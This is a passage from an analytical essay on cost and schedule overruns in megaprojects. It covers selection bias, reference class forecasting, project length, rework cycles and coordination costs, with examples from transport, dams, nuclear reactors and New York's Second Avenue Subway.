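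Eliasson and Fosgerau also tested this on a real shortlist of 461 road and rail investments for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. Plausible errors led to large overruns among the chosen projects. Those projects were still much better than a random selection, so choosing by forecast was worthwhile even though it guaranteed some disappointment.

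By a rough calculation, selection alone could produce overruns like those in Flyvbjerg's transport data. Suppose each project was chosen because it had the lowest estimate among three options that would really cost the same, and the estimating error was 22%. The chosen project comes in under its estimate only if all three estimates were too high, which happens one time in eight. So 87.5% of projects would overrun, and the average overrun would be about 29%. The actual figures were 86% and 28%.

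An error of 22% is believable, since Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found that predictions of time are off by 20–30% on average. The real overruns were more spread out than in this model, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points instead of about 30. Governments also choose projects for many reasons besides cost, which weakens the selection effect. The calculation shows that an average overrun of 28%, with nearly nine projects in ten over budget, is not evidence of lying, but it doesn't show that selection caused the overruns. Eliasson and Fosgerau agree that deception happens, and say only that nobody can infer it from the bias.

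Even the best circumstantial evidence for lying could also be explained by selection. Road projects overran by 20% and rail projects by 45%. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suggested that this might be because the United States distributes most highway money to states by formula, so road planners gain little from a low estimate. But formula funding also reduces selection, which would make overruns smaller even if no planner lied.

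Selection happens a second time when the government hires a contractor. Buyers tend to choose from the lower bids, which come disproportionately from firms that have underestimated the job. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 software companies bid for the same project. The 17 firms that had taken part in a preliminary study bid 70% more on average than the others. A buyer who takes a low bid may therefore be choosing the firm that knows least about the work. But when the researchers' own group hired seven firms to build the same system, the firm that predicted the least time, only 18% of the median prediction, turned out to be the most competent and finished on time.

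This second round affects overruns measured from the contract, and the choice between projects affects overruns measured from the decision to build. Experienced bidders can protect themselves by raising their prices. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest adding about 15% to the estimate in a typical software tender with five to ten competitors.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting is a way to make planners take the outside view. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed it in 2003, and the Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes the steps. The planner first chooses a reference class of past projects, then works out the distribution of their costs or durations, including how often the worst results occurred. Finally, the planner compares the new project with that group and places it in the distribution.

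Flyvbjerg simplified the method. Instead of the projects' costs, he collects their overruns, and then adds a percentage to the new project's own estimate. Suppose a city plans a railway with an estimate of $2 billion at the decision to build. In the 2002 data, rail projects overran by an average of 45%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. If the overruns followed a bell curve, the city would have to add 45% for an even chance of staying within budget, which makes $2.9 billion. For an 80% chance it would have to add

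45% + 0.84 × 38% ≈ 77%

and budget about $3.5 billion. With a long enough list of past projects there is no need to assume a bell curve, because the planner can rank the overruns and read off the one that 80% of projects stayed below.

This version keeps the useful information in the planners' own estimate. Buehler's students predicted dates that were far too early, but those who predicted later dates tended to finish later. Multiplying every best guess by 1.64 would have removed the average error and kept the predictions in the same order.

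On small tasks the outside view has a reasonable record. In the experiments by Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld it made predictions more accurate. In Buehler's it only removed the bias, which is still useful to someone budgeting for many projects at once. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used data from real projects to compare reference class forecasting with ordinary methods, including computer simulation of the project plan and extrapolation from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best on both cost and time, though these were ordinary commercial projects and not megaprojects.

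The record on large public projects is harder to judge. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had estimated £320 million, and the reference class gave £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line that opened in 2014, over much of the same route, cost £776 million, so the forecast was closer to the planners' estimate than to the final cost. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and even a perfect 80% budget is exceeded one time in five.

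Applying the same uplift to every project also does little to improve decisions. As Eliasson and Fosgerau point out, adding 45% to every candidate's estimated cost leaves their ranking unchanged, so a government with money for 100 projects picks the same 100. The choice improves only if some classes of project need a larger uplift than others and planners know which in advance. A uniform uplift still gives the treasury a more realistic estimate of its programme's total cost.

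The estimate also depends on which class the planner chooses. Someone planning the first telescope of its kind might get very different answers by comparing it with other telescopes, other spacecraft or other projects with new technology. A planner who wants approval can pick the class with the smallest overruns. Because overruns have fat tails, the average in a small class also depends on whether it happens to include a disaster. A percentile, such as the 80% figure, is more stable than the average.

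Higher estimates may also raise actual costs. Some economists have defended low estimates by arguing that contractors spend whatever money is available. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a case where rewarding project leaders for accurate predictions led them to predict more time and then work less productively, so that the results matched their predictions. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl reply that an understated cost can lead a government to start a project that isn't worth building, or to pass over a better one. The Webb telescope also gives reason to doubt the defence of low budgets, since its managers kept within their annual budgets by postponing work, which then cost more.

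### How much of the overrun record this explains

For transport projects, low first estimates could explain nearly all of the average overrun without any extra difficulty in the work. Selection among honest estimates can reproduce the 2002 figures by itself, and optimism and misrepresentation would add to the effect. Evidence from Norway supports this explanation. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a report on 31 large road projects there, which had an average overrun of 0% against the budgets set at the start of the work. The same roads cost 53% more than the early estimates that the government had given to parliament, so most of the increase came before construction. Some of it may have paid for additions to the plans, or for difficulties that engineers found when they looked more closely.

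Governments usually choose between projects on cost and benefits, so selection should affect completion dates less than costs, unless projects with low cost estimates also tend to have short schedules.

The typical IT project comes in on budget, although all three causes should push most projects over their estimates, as they do in transport. Nearly all of the average IT overrun comes from a small minority of projects that go far over. These extreme cases are what needs explaining in IT, and optimism at the start cannot explain why one workflow system cost 283 times its budget while thousands of similar projects went to plan.

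Correcting the estimates would not remove the spread in other sectors either. If every rail planner in the 2002 data had added 45% to the estimate, the average overrun would have been about zero, but the standard deviation would still have been 26% of the corrected estimate. About one line in six would have cost at least 26% more than the corrected estimate.

The differences between types of project are also too large to blame on planners alone. Solar farms have optimistic planners, competing bids and sponsors who want approval, yet their average cost overrun is 1%, against 120% for nuclear power. Selection could in principle produce even the nuclear figure, if ten options competed each time and the estimates had an error of around 30%. But that would not explain why engineers can estimate the cost of a solar farm so much more accurately than that of a reactor. Optimism, misrepresentation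 and selection can produce a low estimate only when the cost is uncertain. If everyone knows what a project will cost, planners cannot fool themselves or anybody else, and the option that looks cheapest is the cheapest. Part of the overrun that we attribute to low estimates may therefore depend on how unpredictable the work is.

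## Whether length itself makes a project harder

Length may be one reason some projects are hard to predict. In a ten-year project, prices have longer to rise than in a three-year one, governments have longer to change their plans, and engineers can build on a mistake for years before anyone notices it. If these effects matter, long projects should overrun by a larger percentage than short ones, even when their planners are equally honest.

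### Overruns and years of work

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2004), in *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?*, looked for this pattern in the 258 transport projects behind their 2002 averages. They counted a project's length from the decision to build until it opened, and they had that figure for 111 projects. Ten of these took 13 years or more and did not fit a straight line, so the researchers left them out. The line for the other 101 is

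cost overrun (%) = 0.4 + 4.64 × years

On this line, a three-year project overruns by about 14% and a ten-year project by about 47%. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 2.1 to 7.2 percentage points a year, so the relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. But length accounts for only 12% of the variation in overruns. Even if we knew each project's exact length in advance, using the line would reduce the typical error in predicting its overrun by only about 6%.

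North American projects overran less than the others, and North American roads, bridges and tunnels also took less time, so part of the slope of a single line through all the data comes from differences between regions. When the researchers fitted parallel lines for Europe, North America and the rest of the world, the slope fell to 3.28 points a year.

They also concluded that the type of project stops mattering once we know its length, which seems too strong. Railways in their data took 6.3 years on average and roads 4.3. At 4.64 points of overrun a year, the two extra years would explain about 9 points, but rail overran by 25 points more than road in the full sample. A test on 101 projects could easily miss the remaining difference.

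Project size, measured by forecast cost, had a weaker relationship with overruns than length did. Among the 131 projects with known forecast costs, expensive roads and railways had no larger percentage overruns than cheap ones. For bridges and tunnels, excluding two very long projects, each tenfold increase in forecast cost added 23 percentage points to the overrun. Size and length did not correlate significantly, so length was probably not just a stand-in for budget.

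### Which way the cause runs

Projects that run into trouble take longer. Suppose three roads each have a budget of $100 million and a five-year schedule. One goes to plan. Another hits soft ground, which adds $5 million and a year, and the third crosses contaminated land, which adds $10 million and two years. If we plot cost overrun against actual duration, the overrun rises by five percentage points for each extra year, although all three roads had the same planned length.

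Flyvbjerg and colleagues inferred from their slope that each year of delay on a billion-dollar project would cost $46 million on average. Their data cannot show this, because they compared different projects, not the same project with and without a delay.

Planned length is a better test because planners set it before the trouble starts. In *Should we build more large dams?*, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) used it to study 245 large dams in 65 countries, which were scheduled to take 6.1 years on average and took 8.6. They estimated that each extra year in the schedule adds about 5–6% to the cost overrun. The effect is larger for dams that are further over budget, because they fitted their model to the ratio of estimated to actual cost. Going from a six-year to a seven-year schedule adds about 6 percentage points for a dam with the mean overrun of 96%, but only about 2.5 for one with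 the median overrun of 27%.

The dam data also suggest that more than half of the association between length and cost overrun comes from trouble making projects longer. On the scales that Ansar and colleagues used, cost overrun had a correlation of 0.27 with actual length and 0.16 with planned length, so actual length explains about 7% of the variation in overrun and planned length about 3%. Dams with longer schedules also ran late by a slightly smaller percentage than the rest, but sorting by planned length could produce that pattern by itself, as it did with the identical bridges in the previous section.

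Planned length also reflects difficulty, because planners give harder projects more time. Dams with taller or longer walls and bigger power stations had longer schedules, and the researchers treated planned length as a measure of scale as well as time. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, we would need something that makes a project longer without making it harder.

In *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (2013), Michel Berthélemy and Lina Escobar Rangel used expected electricity demand to estimate how construction time affects a reactor's cost. A power company that expects demand to grow has a reason to finish a reactor quickly, and one that expects little growth can take its time, but the forecast should not otherwise change what the reactor costs to build. In 128 observations from the United States and France, a reactor that took 10% longer cost about 20% more. Berthélemy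 and Escobar Rangel suggested that some of this was the expense of keeping workers and equipment on site.

The estimate depends on which other factors the model includes. Adding the stock of nuclear patents, as a measure of innovation, lowered the estimated extra cost of a 10% longer build to about 11%, with a large margin of error. Demand forecasts may also be related to cost in ways other than through build time. In the United States, they weakened in the 1970s while safety rules were becoming stricter, and the model may not fully separate the two effects. The study also measured cost rather than overrun, so the extra cost of a slow build may have been expected.

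Cantarelli, van Wee and colleagues (2012), in *Different Cost Performance*, found that the cost overruns of 78 Dutch transport projects rose by 3.74 points with each year between the decision to build and the opening. When they split that period at the start of construction, each extra year before construction added 5.0 points, while each extra year of construction made almost no difference (−0.15 points).

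Cantarelli and colleagues think strategic misrepresentation is the most likely reason. Promoters get a small, cheap project approved and then add to it, and a longer preparation period gives them more chances to add. But they also say the causality is uncertain. A motorway that a town opposes might take longer to prepare and also need more noise barriers, and hurrying the preparation could just move the dispute and its cost into the construction period.

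Research on power projects also suggests that the effect depends on the kind of project. *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent, 2014) covers 401 electricity projects in 57 countries. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, longer delays went with larger cost overruns for dams, nuclear plants and transmission lines, but much less so for wind farms and thermal plants. Delayed solar farms became cheaper, probably because panel prices were falling.

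A 2025 study by Sovacool and Hanee Ryu covered 662 energy projects. Day reports in Air Quality News that cost overruns jumped once a project was more than 87.5% late, but the problems that delayed those projects could easily have raised their costs too. The study also found a higher risk of cost escalation above 1,561 megawatts of capacity, according to Hurley's summary for Boston University. This link between size and cost escalation fits the dams better than the roads and railways.

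### Exposure to outside events

The longer a project lasts, the more events outside its planners' control can affect it. In a country that votes every four years, a ten-year project faces at least two national elections. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, about 73% of the original team remain after three years and 35% after ten. The customer's needs may change too. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of earlier studies, lists heavy rain, strikes, inflation, changes of scope and pressure from local government among the main causes of rising costs on road projects in Zambia.

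The effect of prices is the easiest of these to calculate. If construction prices rise 2% a year faster than prices in general, a project that spends its money evenly over four years will cost about 4% more than estimated, in constant prices, and one that spends it over ten years will cost about 11% more. That is a little over one percentage point for each extra year, so rising prices could account for part of the slope in the transport data but probably not all of it. Even after removing inflation from the costs, Ansar and colleagues found larger overruns in countries with high long-term inflation, which they took as a sign of poor economic management.

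Other events come all at once. In 1971 an American court decision, Calvert Cliffs, forced the nuclear regulator to revise its rules and require changes to existing designs. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that the decision affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had a similar effect. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that it lengthened construction in the United States by about 31%, and that the extra time raised costs by about 70%, or by about a third in their model with patents. They found no sign that the accident raised costs in any other way.

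The Višegrad dam in Bosnia may be another case in which length made a project harder. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) covers 269 dams, and Višegrad's cost overrun of 5,142% is the largest. It alone adds 19 points to the mean overrun of 96%. The report dates the project from 1980 to 1995, a period that includes the break-up of Yugoslavia and most of the Bosnian war. Hyperinflation in the same period makes any comparison in constant prices doubtful.

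A longer project can have more disruptions without a larger percentage overrun. If each strike delays a site by two months, a project that is twice as long will have about twice as many strikes, but its schedule is also twice as long, so the percentage stays the same. The percentage grows with length only when an event disrupts a share of the whole project, as a new safety rule does when it applies to everything already built.

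If such events happen independently of each other, once every two years on average, and each adds 9% to the original estimate, the average overrun grows by 4.5 percentage points a year, close to the transport figure.

| Planned length | Chance of no event | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 13.5% | 11 points |
| 10 years | 0.7% | 45% | 20 points |

As with the rail estimates in the previous section, adding the average to every budget would not reduce the spread, because planners could not tell which ten-year projects would have eight events and which would have two. Finishing projects sooner could reduce it, since a shorter project is exposed to fewer events.

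The Dutch figures are evidence against giving exposure too much weight. If price rises, strikes and staff losses caused most of the overrun, it should have grown with each year of construction as well as each year of preparation. But the Netherlands is stable, and the average project in the sample was only about five kilometres long. Overruns on a dam in a country with high inflation might follow a different pattern.

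### The rework cycle

The rework cycle is a model of one source of delay inside a project. It comes from system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities such as staff, errors and unfinished work affect each other over time. Project management is one of the method's most successful uses, according to Lyneis and Ford's *System dynamics applied to project management* (2007). The consultant Kenneth Cooper developed the model while analysing large projects for clients, and the account below follows his paper *The rework cycle* (1993).

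Some of the work that staff complete is right and never needs attention again. Cooper calls this share the quality of the work. The rest contains errors that nobody has found yet, so managers count it as finished. Cooper calls this part undiscovered rework.

Other people then build on the faulty work. An engineer might size a pump from a wrong drawing, and an electrician might lay cable to suit the pump. Staff find the error months or years later, during a test or a later stage, often when teams first connect their parts. They then have to redo the original task and whatever depended on it. They make errors in the repairs too, so some of the work has to be redone again.

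Suppose a team has 100 drawings to produce and gets 70% right on each pass. It redoes 30 after the first pass, 9 after the second and 2.7 (on average) after the third. The total is

100 + 30 + 9 + 2.7 + … = 100 / 0.7 ≈ 143 drawings

If a team gets a share q of its work right on each pass, the total effort is 1/q times the effort of doing everything once. A team that gets 70% right will therefore overrun a plan that allows for only one pass by 43%, even without outside events, dishonesty or damage from late discovery. But if the team knew its 70% rate from past projects, it could have included the extra 43% in the plan. Cooper complains that the standard planning methods left rework out.

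In a companion article, Cooper (1993) estimated q for dozens of development projects, mostly from how often staff had to revise their work. For example, if a team issues 500 drawings in one round of revision and has to revise 350 of them again, q for that round is 1 − 350/500 = 0.3. The table gives his ranges for the number of full rounds of rework, and the q and total effort they imply.

| Type of design work | Full rounds of rework | Share right on each pass (q) | Total effort compared with one pass |
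|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | up to 1.5 | 40% or more | up to 2.5 times |
| Large construction projects | 0.5 to 2.5 | 29–67% | 1.5 to 3.5 times |
| Electronic systems | 1 to 9 | 10–50% | 2 to 10 times |
| Military aerospace | 4 or more | 20% or less | 5 times or more |

The construction projects were power plants and warships, all large enough to count as megaprojects. Cooper thinks q depends mainly on how large a technological leap a project attempts. He admits his sample is biased, because companies rarely call in consultants when a project is going well. He also sold consulting based on the model, which is a reason to treat his figures as rough.

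The figures apply to design, and physical construction needs much less rework. *Modeling the Impact of Design Rework on Transportation Infrastructure Construction Project Performance* cites earlier research in which rework during construction added up to 12.4% of the contract price to construction costs. Design seems to cause most of that rework. *Forensic project management* cites an estimate of more than 70% across construction and engineering. Data on contract claims partly support this. Construction Briefing reports that wrong, incomplete or late designs affected 44.8% of projects, against 38.8% for changes of scope.

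### Building on errors

The 1.43 in the example applies only if fixing an error means redoing just the faulty task. Fixing the error takes more effort if other tasks already depend on that task.

Suppose a design has four steps, each of which builds on the one before, and the team has a 70% chance of getting each step right. If the team checks each step before starting the next, each step takes 1.43 attempts on average, and the whole design takes 5.7 steps' worth of work. If the team checks only when the design is complete, a mistake in step one also spoils steps two, three and four. The team then has to redo everything from the earliest mistake onwards and check again, which takes 8.3 steps' worth of work on average, or 2.07 times the plan.

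With n steps between checks, the general formula is

effort / plan = 1 + ((1 − q) / q) × ((n + 1) / 2)

If a team has probability q of getting a step right, it gets the step wrong (1 − q)/q times on average before succeeding, or 0.43 times when q is 0.7. Each mistake wastes the work on that step and every later step up to the next check, which averages (n + 1)/2 steps across all positions in a chain of n steps.

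| Steps between checks | Effort if 70% is right | Effort if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 times the plan | 1.11 times the plan |
| 4 | 2.07 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 1.61 |
| 20 | 5.50 | 2.17 |

This overstates the damage in many real projects, since staff can often adjust a later step without restarting it. It also assumes that each check finds every error, which makes the figures too low.

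The formula does not include the project's total length. With a check after every step, a chain of 400 steps costs 1.43 times its plan, and so does a chain of four. In this model, a longer project is proportionally harder only if it also goes longer between checks. The same would be true of an AI agent that builds on its own unchecked work.

Real projects seem to go longer between checks as they get longer. Cooper found that teams typically took between a quarter and three-quarters of the scheduled design time to discover an error, which is three to nine months on a one-year design and one to three years on a four-year design. If that proportion holds, the number of steps built on an error before it is discovered grows with the length of the project, and so does the percentage overrun.

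Late discovery of errors also means that managers do not know how far along they are. One of Cooper's clients had 1,000 people developing a new system, which seemed to be between two-thirds and three-quarters complete. A year later it seemed to have made no progress. By Cooper's reconstruction, the project had been about 30% complete when managers reported 70%. During the year it reached about 60%, but staff were also finding old errors, so the reported figure stayed at 70%.

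Managers often respond to a delay in ways that make it worse. Cooper (1994), in *The $2,000 hour*, describes how they order overtime, press people to produce more and hire quickly. These measures can lower quality, which creates more rework. New and existing staff also spend time explaining things to each other.

### What faster checking can change

The formula separates the extra work due to making errors from the extra work due to finding them late. With ten steps between checks and 70% of the work right on each pass, a project takes 3.36 times its planned effort. If the team caught every error immediately, errors would still add 0.43 times the planned effort. The other 1.93, about four-fifths of the excess, comes from building on errors, and more frequent checks could remove it.

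Raising quality and discovering errors sooner help in different conditions. In Cooper's simulations, faster discovery shortened projects most when quality was neither very high nor very low. When quality is very high, there are few errors to discover. When nearly everything is wrong, the repairs mostly fail too, so he advises raising quality first. He also describes a client that began testing its products much earlier. Its testing costs rose, but the total time and cost of its projects fell significantly. This is weak evidence because it is one company's experience as told by its consultant, although it agrees with the arithmetic.

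More oversight can make a project later and more expensive. Marginal Revolution's *Oversight of cost overruns does not always help* (2019) quotes a study of 262,857 projects for US federal agencies. Officials actively oversee contractors on projects with budgets above a cutoff and waive most of the checks below it, which let the researchers isolate the effect of oversight. Oversight increased delays by 6.1–13.8% and cost overruns by 1.4–1.6%, and it did the most harm when the contractor had no experience of public projects. Inspections may hold up the work without finding design errors any sooner.

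Speeding up the work can also lead to more errors and delays. Cooper found that errors multiply faster when teams run dependent tasks in parallel, because more people build on each mistake before anyone finds it. In *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net zero energy*, experienced clean energy practitioners expected the recent push for speed to make estimates less accurate and delays more frequent.

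Some feedback cannot come early. Engineers learn what rock lies under a dam partly by digging, and the Webb telescope's engineers could not test it fully deployed in a vacuum chamber. When nobody can check a step before the next one begins, the delay in feedback is inherent in the task, and better management cannot remove the difficulty that a longer chain of such steps adds. Errors in work that nobody has done before are also inherent in the task, but the wide range of q within each of Cooper's categories suggests that organisations differ a good deal in how many errors they make even on such work.

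Nuclear reactors give some idea of how much of a project's length is inherent in the task. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's sample of 291 reactors, construction took an average of 4.1 years in Japan and 9.3 in the United States, although the average reactor was nearly the same size in both countries. Safety rules and designs differed, so an American builder could not have just copied the Japanese schedule. But the gap is too large for the physical work to explain most of the nine years. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel also found that reactors took longer when a country was building many different designs at once. One reason they give is that the safety regulator has to assess each design separately, so builders wait longer for approval.

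## How much of the trouble is coordination

American reactors took more than twice as long to build as Japanese ones of nearly the same size, so how people organise the work seems to matter a great deal. Some of the overhead of dividing work follows from arithmetic and would affect any large team. The rest depends on the organisation, and we can estimate it by comparing organisations that attempted nearly the same task.

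### More people, more links

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, IBM's operating system for its mainframe computers in the 1960s. The project ran late, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. Newcomers have to be taught by the people who are already behind, and everybody has more colleagues to keep informed.

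In a team of n people, each person has n − 1 colleagues. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of links between people is

links = n(n − 1) / 2

| People | Links | Colleagues per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 49 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 499 |

Suppose each pair of people on a team spends 15 minutes a week communicating. In a team of five, each person spends one hour a week on this. In a team of 50 it takes about 12 hours, and in a team of 500 it would take 125 hours, about three times a 40-hour week. The team's output would peak at about 80 people, who would each spend half the week communicating and together do the work of 40. A team of 100 would do the work of 38.

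No organisation lets 500 people all talk to each other. If it splits them into 50 teams of ten, each with a leader who talks to the other leaders, there are 2,250 links inside the teams and 1,225 between leaders. The total of 3,475 is less than 3% of the 124,750 links possible among 500 people. But two engineers in different teams now have to pass a question through two leaders, which takes longer and gives each leader a chance to garble it. The full count is therefore an upper limit on the burden of communication, and the actual burden depends on whether people who need each other's answers are in the same team.

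Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. Suppose a team of five takes on three more people. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing, and teaching them takes one and a half person-months of the others' time. After that, each of the eight works at 90% of the old rate, because the team has 28 links to maintain instead of 10. If 15 person-months of work remained when the newcomers joined, the larger team would finish in 2.6 months instead of 3. If only 5 person-months remained, it would take 1.2 months instead of one. Adding the three people saves time only if the original team had more than about 1.7 months left. So the law is about late additions, and a manager who hires early in a ten-year project has plenty of time to make up the work lost to training.

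### Where parallel work meets

Dividing work also causes delay when nobody needs to talk at all. Suppose ten teams each build one part of a machine. Each part takes 10 months on average, with a standard deviation of 2 months, and assembly can start only when all ten parts are ready. By the same arithmetic that made the cheapest-looking of ten railway lines overrun, the slowest of the ten parts is on average 1.54 standard deviations late, so it arrives after

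10 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 13 months

The more parts have to meet, the later the last one arrives.

| Parallel parts | Chance that all are ready by month 10 | Average time until the last is ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 months |
| 2 | 25% | 11.1 months |
| 10 | 0.1% | 13.1 months |
| 100 | almost zero | 15.0 months |

Every team's estimate was right on average, but a plan that allows 10 months for this stage overruns by 31% because the ten teams work in parallel and all of them have to finish. The other nine wait an average of 3.4 months for the slowest. If one team had built the ten parts one after another, early finishes would have made up for late ones. The total would have averaged 100 months, with a standard deviation of about 6 and an average overrun of zero.

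The percentage overrun depends on how many parts meet in each stage, not on how long the project lasts. A project with five such stages in a row is planned for 50 months and takes about 65, which is again 31% over. This probably affects megaprojects more than small projects because they have more parts under way at once.

A planner who knows the spread can allow for it by scheduling 14 months, which gives an 80% chance that all ten parts are ready. That would remove the overrun, but the machine would arrive no sooner. To shorten the wait, the organisation has to reduce the number of parts that must be ready together or make each part's delivery time more predictable. With a standard deviation of one month, the last part arrives after 11.5 months.

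The calculation assumes that the parts run late independently. If a strike or a steel shortage delays them all, the last part finishes closer to the others. With a correlation of 0.5 between parts, it arrives at 12.2 months. Fat tails in the durations would make it arrive later.

Evidence on real projects is thin. Defence analysts call the overlap between developing a weapon and producing it "concurrency", and many blame it for rising costs. CNA, an American research organisation, found no relationship between concurrency and cost growth in weapon programmes. It also found no support for the idea that costs rise on either side of an ideal amount of overlap. These findings count somewhat against Cooper's observation that errors multiply when dependent tasks run in parallel. They have little bearing on the arithmetic above, because CNA studied the cost of overlapping two stages and the arithmetic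 concerns time in projects with many parts.

### Ten times the price for a subway

Subways are good for comparing costs because cities worldwide build them for the same purpose with similar machines. The first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway, which opened in 2017, cost about $4.5 billion for about 2.9 kilometres of route, or roughly $1.5 billion per kilometre. Oslo paid $110 million per kilometre for its Løren Line and $330 million per kilometre for its Fornebu Line, according to the Transit Costs Project's *Understanding Transit Infrastructure Costs in American Cities*.

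The project's researchers collected the costs of more than 900 lines in 59 countries and carried out hundreds of interviews for five detailed case studies, on New York, Boston, Stockholm, Istanbul and the cities of Italy. New York had the highest costs in the database, and the researchers concluded that it could build for about a tenth of what it pays now. They attribute the gap to four causes whose effects multiply.

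| Cause | Multiplies the cost by |
|---|---|
| Labour | 1.5 |
| Procurement, including contractors' charges for risk | 2 |
| Design and other soft costs | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Overdesign and overbuilding, mainly of stations | 2.5 to 3 |

The product is between 9 and 12, though the researchers note that procurement may already include some of the soft costs. Because the causes multiply, fixing only one leaves most of the gap. If New York had Italian labour costs and changed nothing else, it would still pay almost seven times too much.

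Procurement and soft costs are the clearest coordination costs, because they arise between the city's transit agency and the firms it hires. When an agency makes a contractor responsible for surprises underground, the contractor raises its bid to cover them. Contractors across the United States also add about 20% for the paperwork that large transit agencies demand. On Second Avenue, contracts for design and project management came to 21% of construction costs, compared with 5–10% in France and about 10% in Italy and Istanbul.

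Some of the overbuilding also comes from divided authority. One arm of the Metropolitan Transportation Authority builds New York's subways and another runs them, and the builders need the operators' approval before they start. The operators asked for extra track crossings and staff rooms. The stations at 72nd and 86th Streets are 400 and 300 metres long, while the trains are 186 metres. Station excavations in France, Sweden and Italy are typically about 5% longer than the train.

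A member of the project showed how much the stations matter in Pedestrian Observations' *Our Construction Costs Reports are Out!* (2023). Stations made up 77% of the physical construction costs on Second Avenue and were three times too expensive. At a normal price they would have cost a third as much, so the whole would have cost

0.23 + 0.77 / 3 ≈ 0.49

of what it did. The stations alone therefore roughly doubled the cost of construction.

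But coordination explains only part of this. New York has built stations with full-length mezzanines, which are passenger halls above the platforms, since the 1930s, and a single agency could keep doing that out of habit. Coordination multiplies New York's costs by about 2.5 if we count only procurement and soft costs, and by 6 to 8 if we also count all the overbuilding. The true figure is probably somewhere between.

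The MTA instead points to construction wages more than double those in London, Paris and Madrid, local regulations, and all-night trains, which force it to install duplicate systems in new stations. Labour accounts for 40–60% of construction costs in New York. If the share is 50%, halving wages would cut the total by a quarter, so high wages multiply the cost by only about 1.3. The Transit Costs Project gets its larger figure of 1.5 by assuming that New York also used fewer workers. New York's tunnel boring machine had 46 workers per shift, and interviewees thought 30 would have been enough. Some of the extra staff are there because each agency and utility sends its own people to the site.

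Difficult ground does not seem to explain the gap either. Italian cities are old, crowded and full of buried ruins, and Istanbul has earthquakes. Engineers everywhere run into unmapped pipes and cables. In Milan, the municipal company that designs the metro also designs the water and sewage works, and Italian law brings all the affected bodies together before construction starts. In New York, contractors complained that the power company did not come on the agreed day to switch off its lines.

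Very little of this tenfold gap shows up as overrun. American light-rail projects in the 2000s came in on budget on average, and the researchers say that overruns have been uncommon in American transit since 2000. American agencies learned to put the waste into the estimate, so in the formula from the first section, W was large but E had grown to include it. Stockholm's new metro lines, by contrast, are fairly cheap by world standards but have overrun, partly because the rules changed midway and required a more expensive design. Overruns are therefore a poor guide to the size of coordination costs, and someone who looked only at them could conclude that New York builds subways better than Stockholm.

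The researchers think efforts to prevent overruns have even made subways more expensive. Contingency funds in the United States sometimes reach 40–50%, and agencies tend to spend them. Similarly, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's project leaders predicted more time and then used it.

### Reactors that got more expensive with practice

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one. Costs usually fall as builders repeat the same work.

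The researchers traced much of the increase to work away from the reactor. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the rise in costs came from indirect costs, which include head-office engineering, purchasing, scheduling and on-site supervision. Most of these are costs of planning and managing the work. They also found that labour productivity at recent plants was as low as one-thirteenth of what the industry expected.

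Safety regulation is the usual rival explanation. Changes in the rules account for only part of the extra cost, according to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* The costs of regulation and coordination are hard to separate, though. When a regulator changes a rule halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plant and supervisors stay on the payroll longer, so the cost of the rule appears under engineering and supervision. Some of the 72% must come from such changes, but a delay with any other cause would also raise the cost of supervision.

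South Korea is the best-known example of falling reactor costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared reactor costs in seven countries and found that Korean construction costs, excluding interest, fell by about half between the first plants of the 1970s and those of the 2000s. A single state-controlled utility ordered the reactors. It settled on a standard design, built several units at each site and kept ordering, so the same firms and engineers moved from one plant to the next. The United States had dozens of utilities, many of which ordered only one or two plants, often with different suppliers and designs.

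The contrast fits the coordination explanation well, but a Korean reactor was not the same task as an American one. Korean engineers based their standard design on an American one, so they avoided some of the mistakes that American builders had already made. They also built most of their plants after the rule changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident, and their workers earned less. Critics including Jonathan Koomey, who studies energy costs, objected that the Korean figures came from the industry and that no outsider had audited them. In 2012 and 2013 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, which suggests that some of the savings came from skipping checks.

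Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that reactors took longer to build in countries building many designs at once, which supports the same explanation with data from more than two countries. Standardisation reduces the number of new agreements that designers, builders and regulators have to reach. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs in the United States rose even for repeated designs, so a standard design is not enough if the firms, site and workforce change each time.

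### Two attempts at one FBI system

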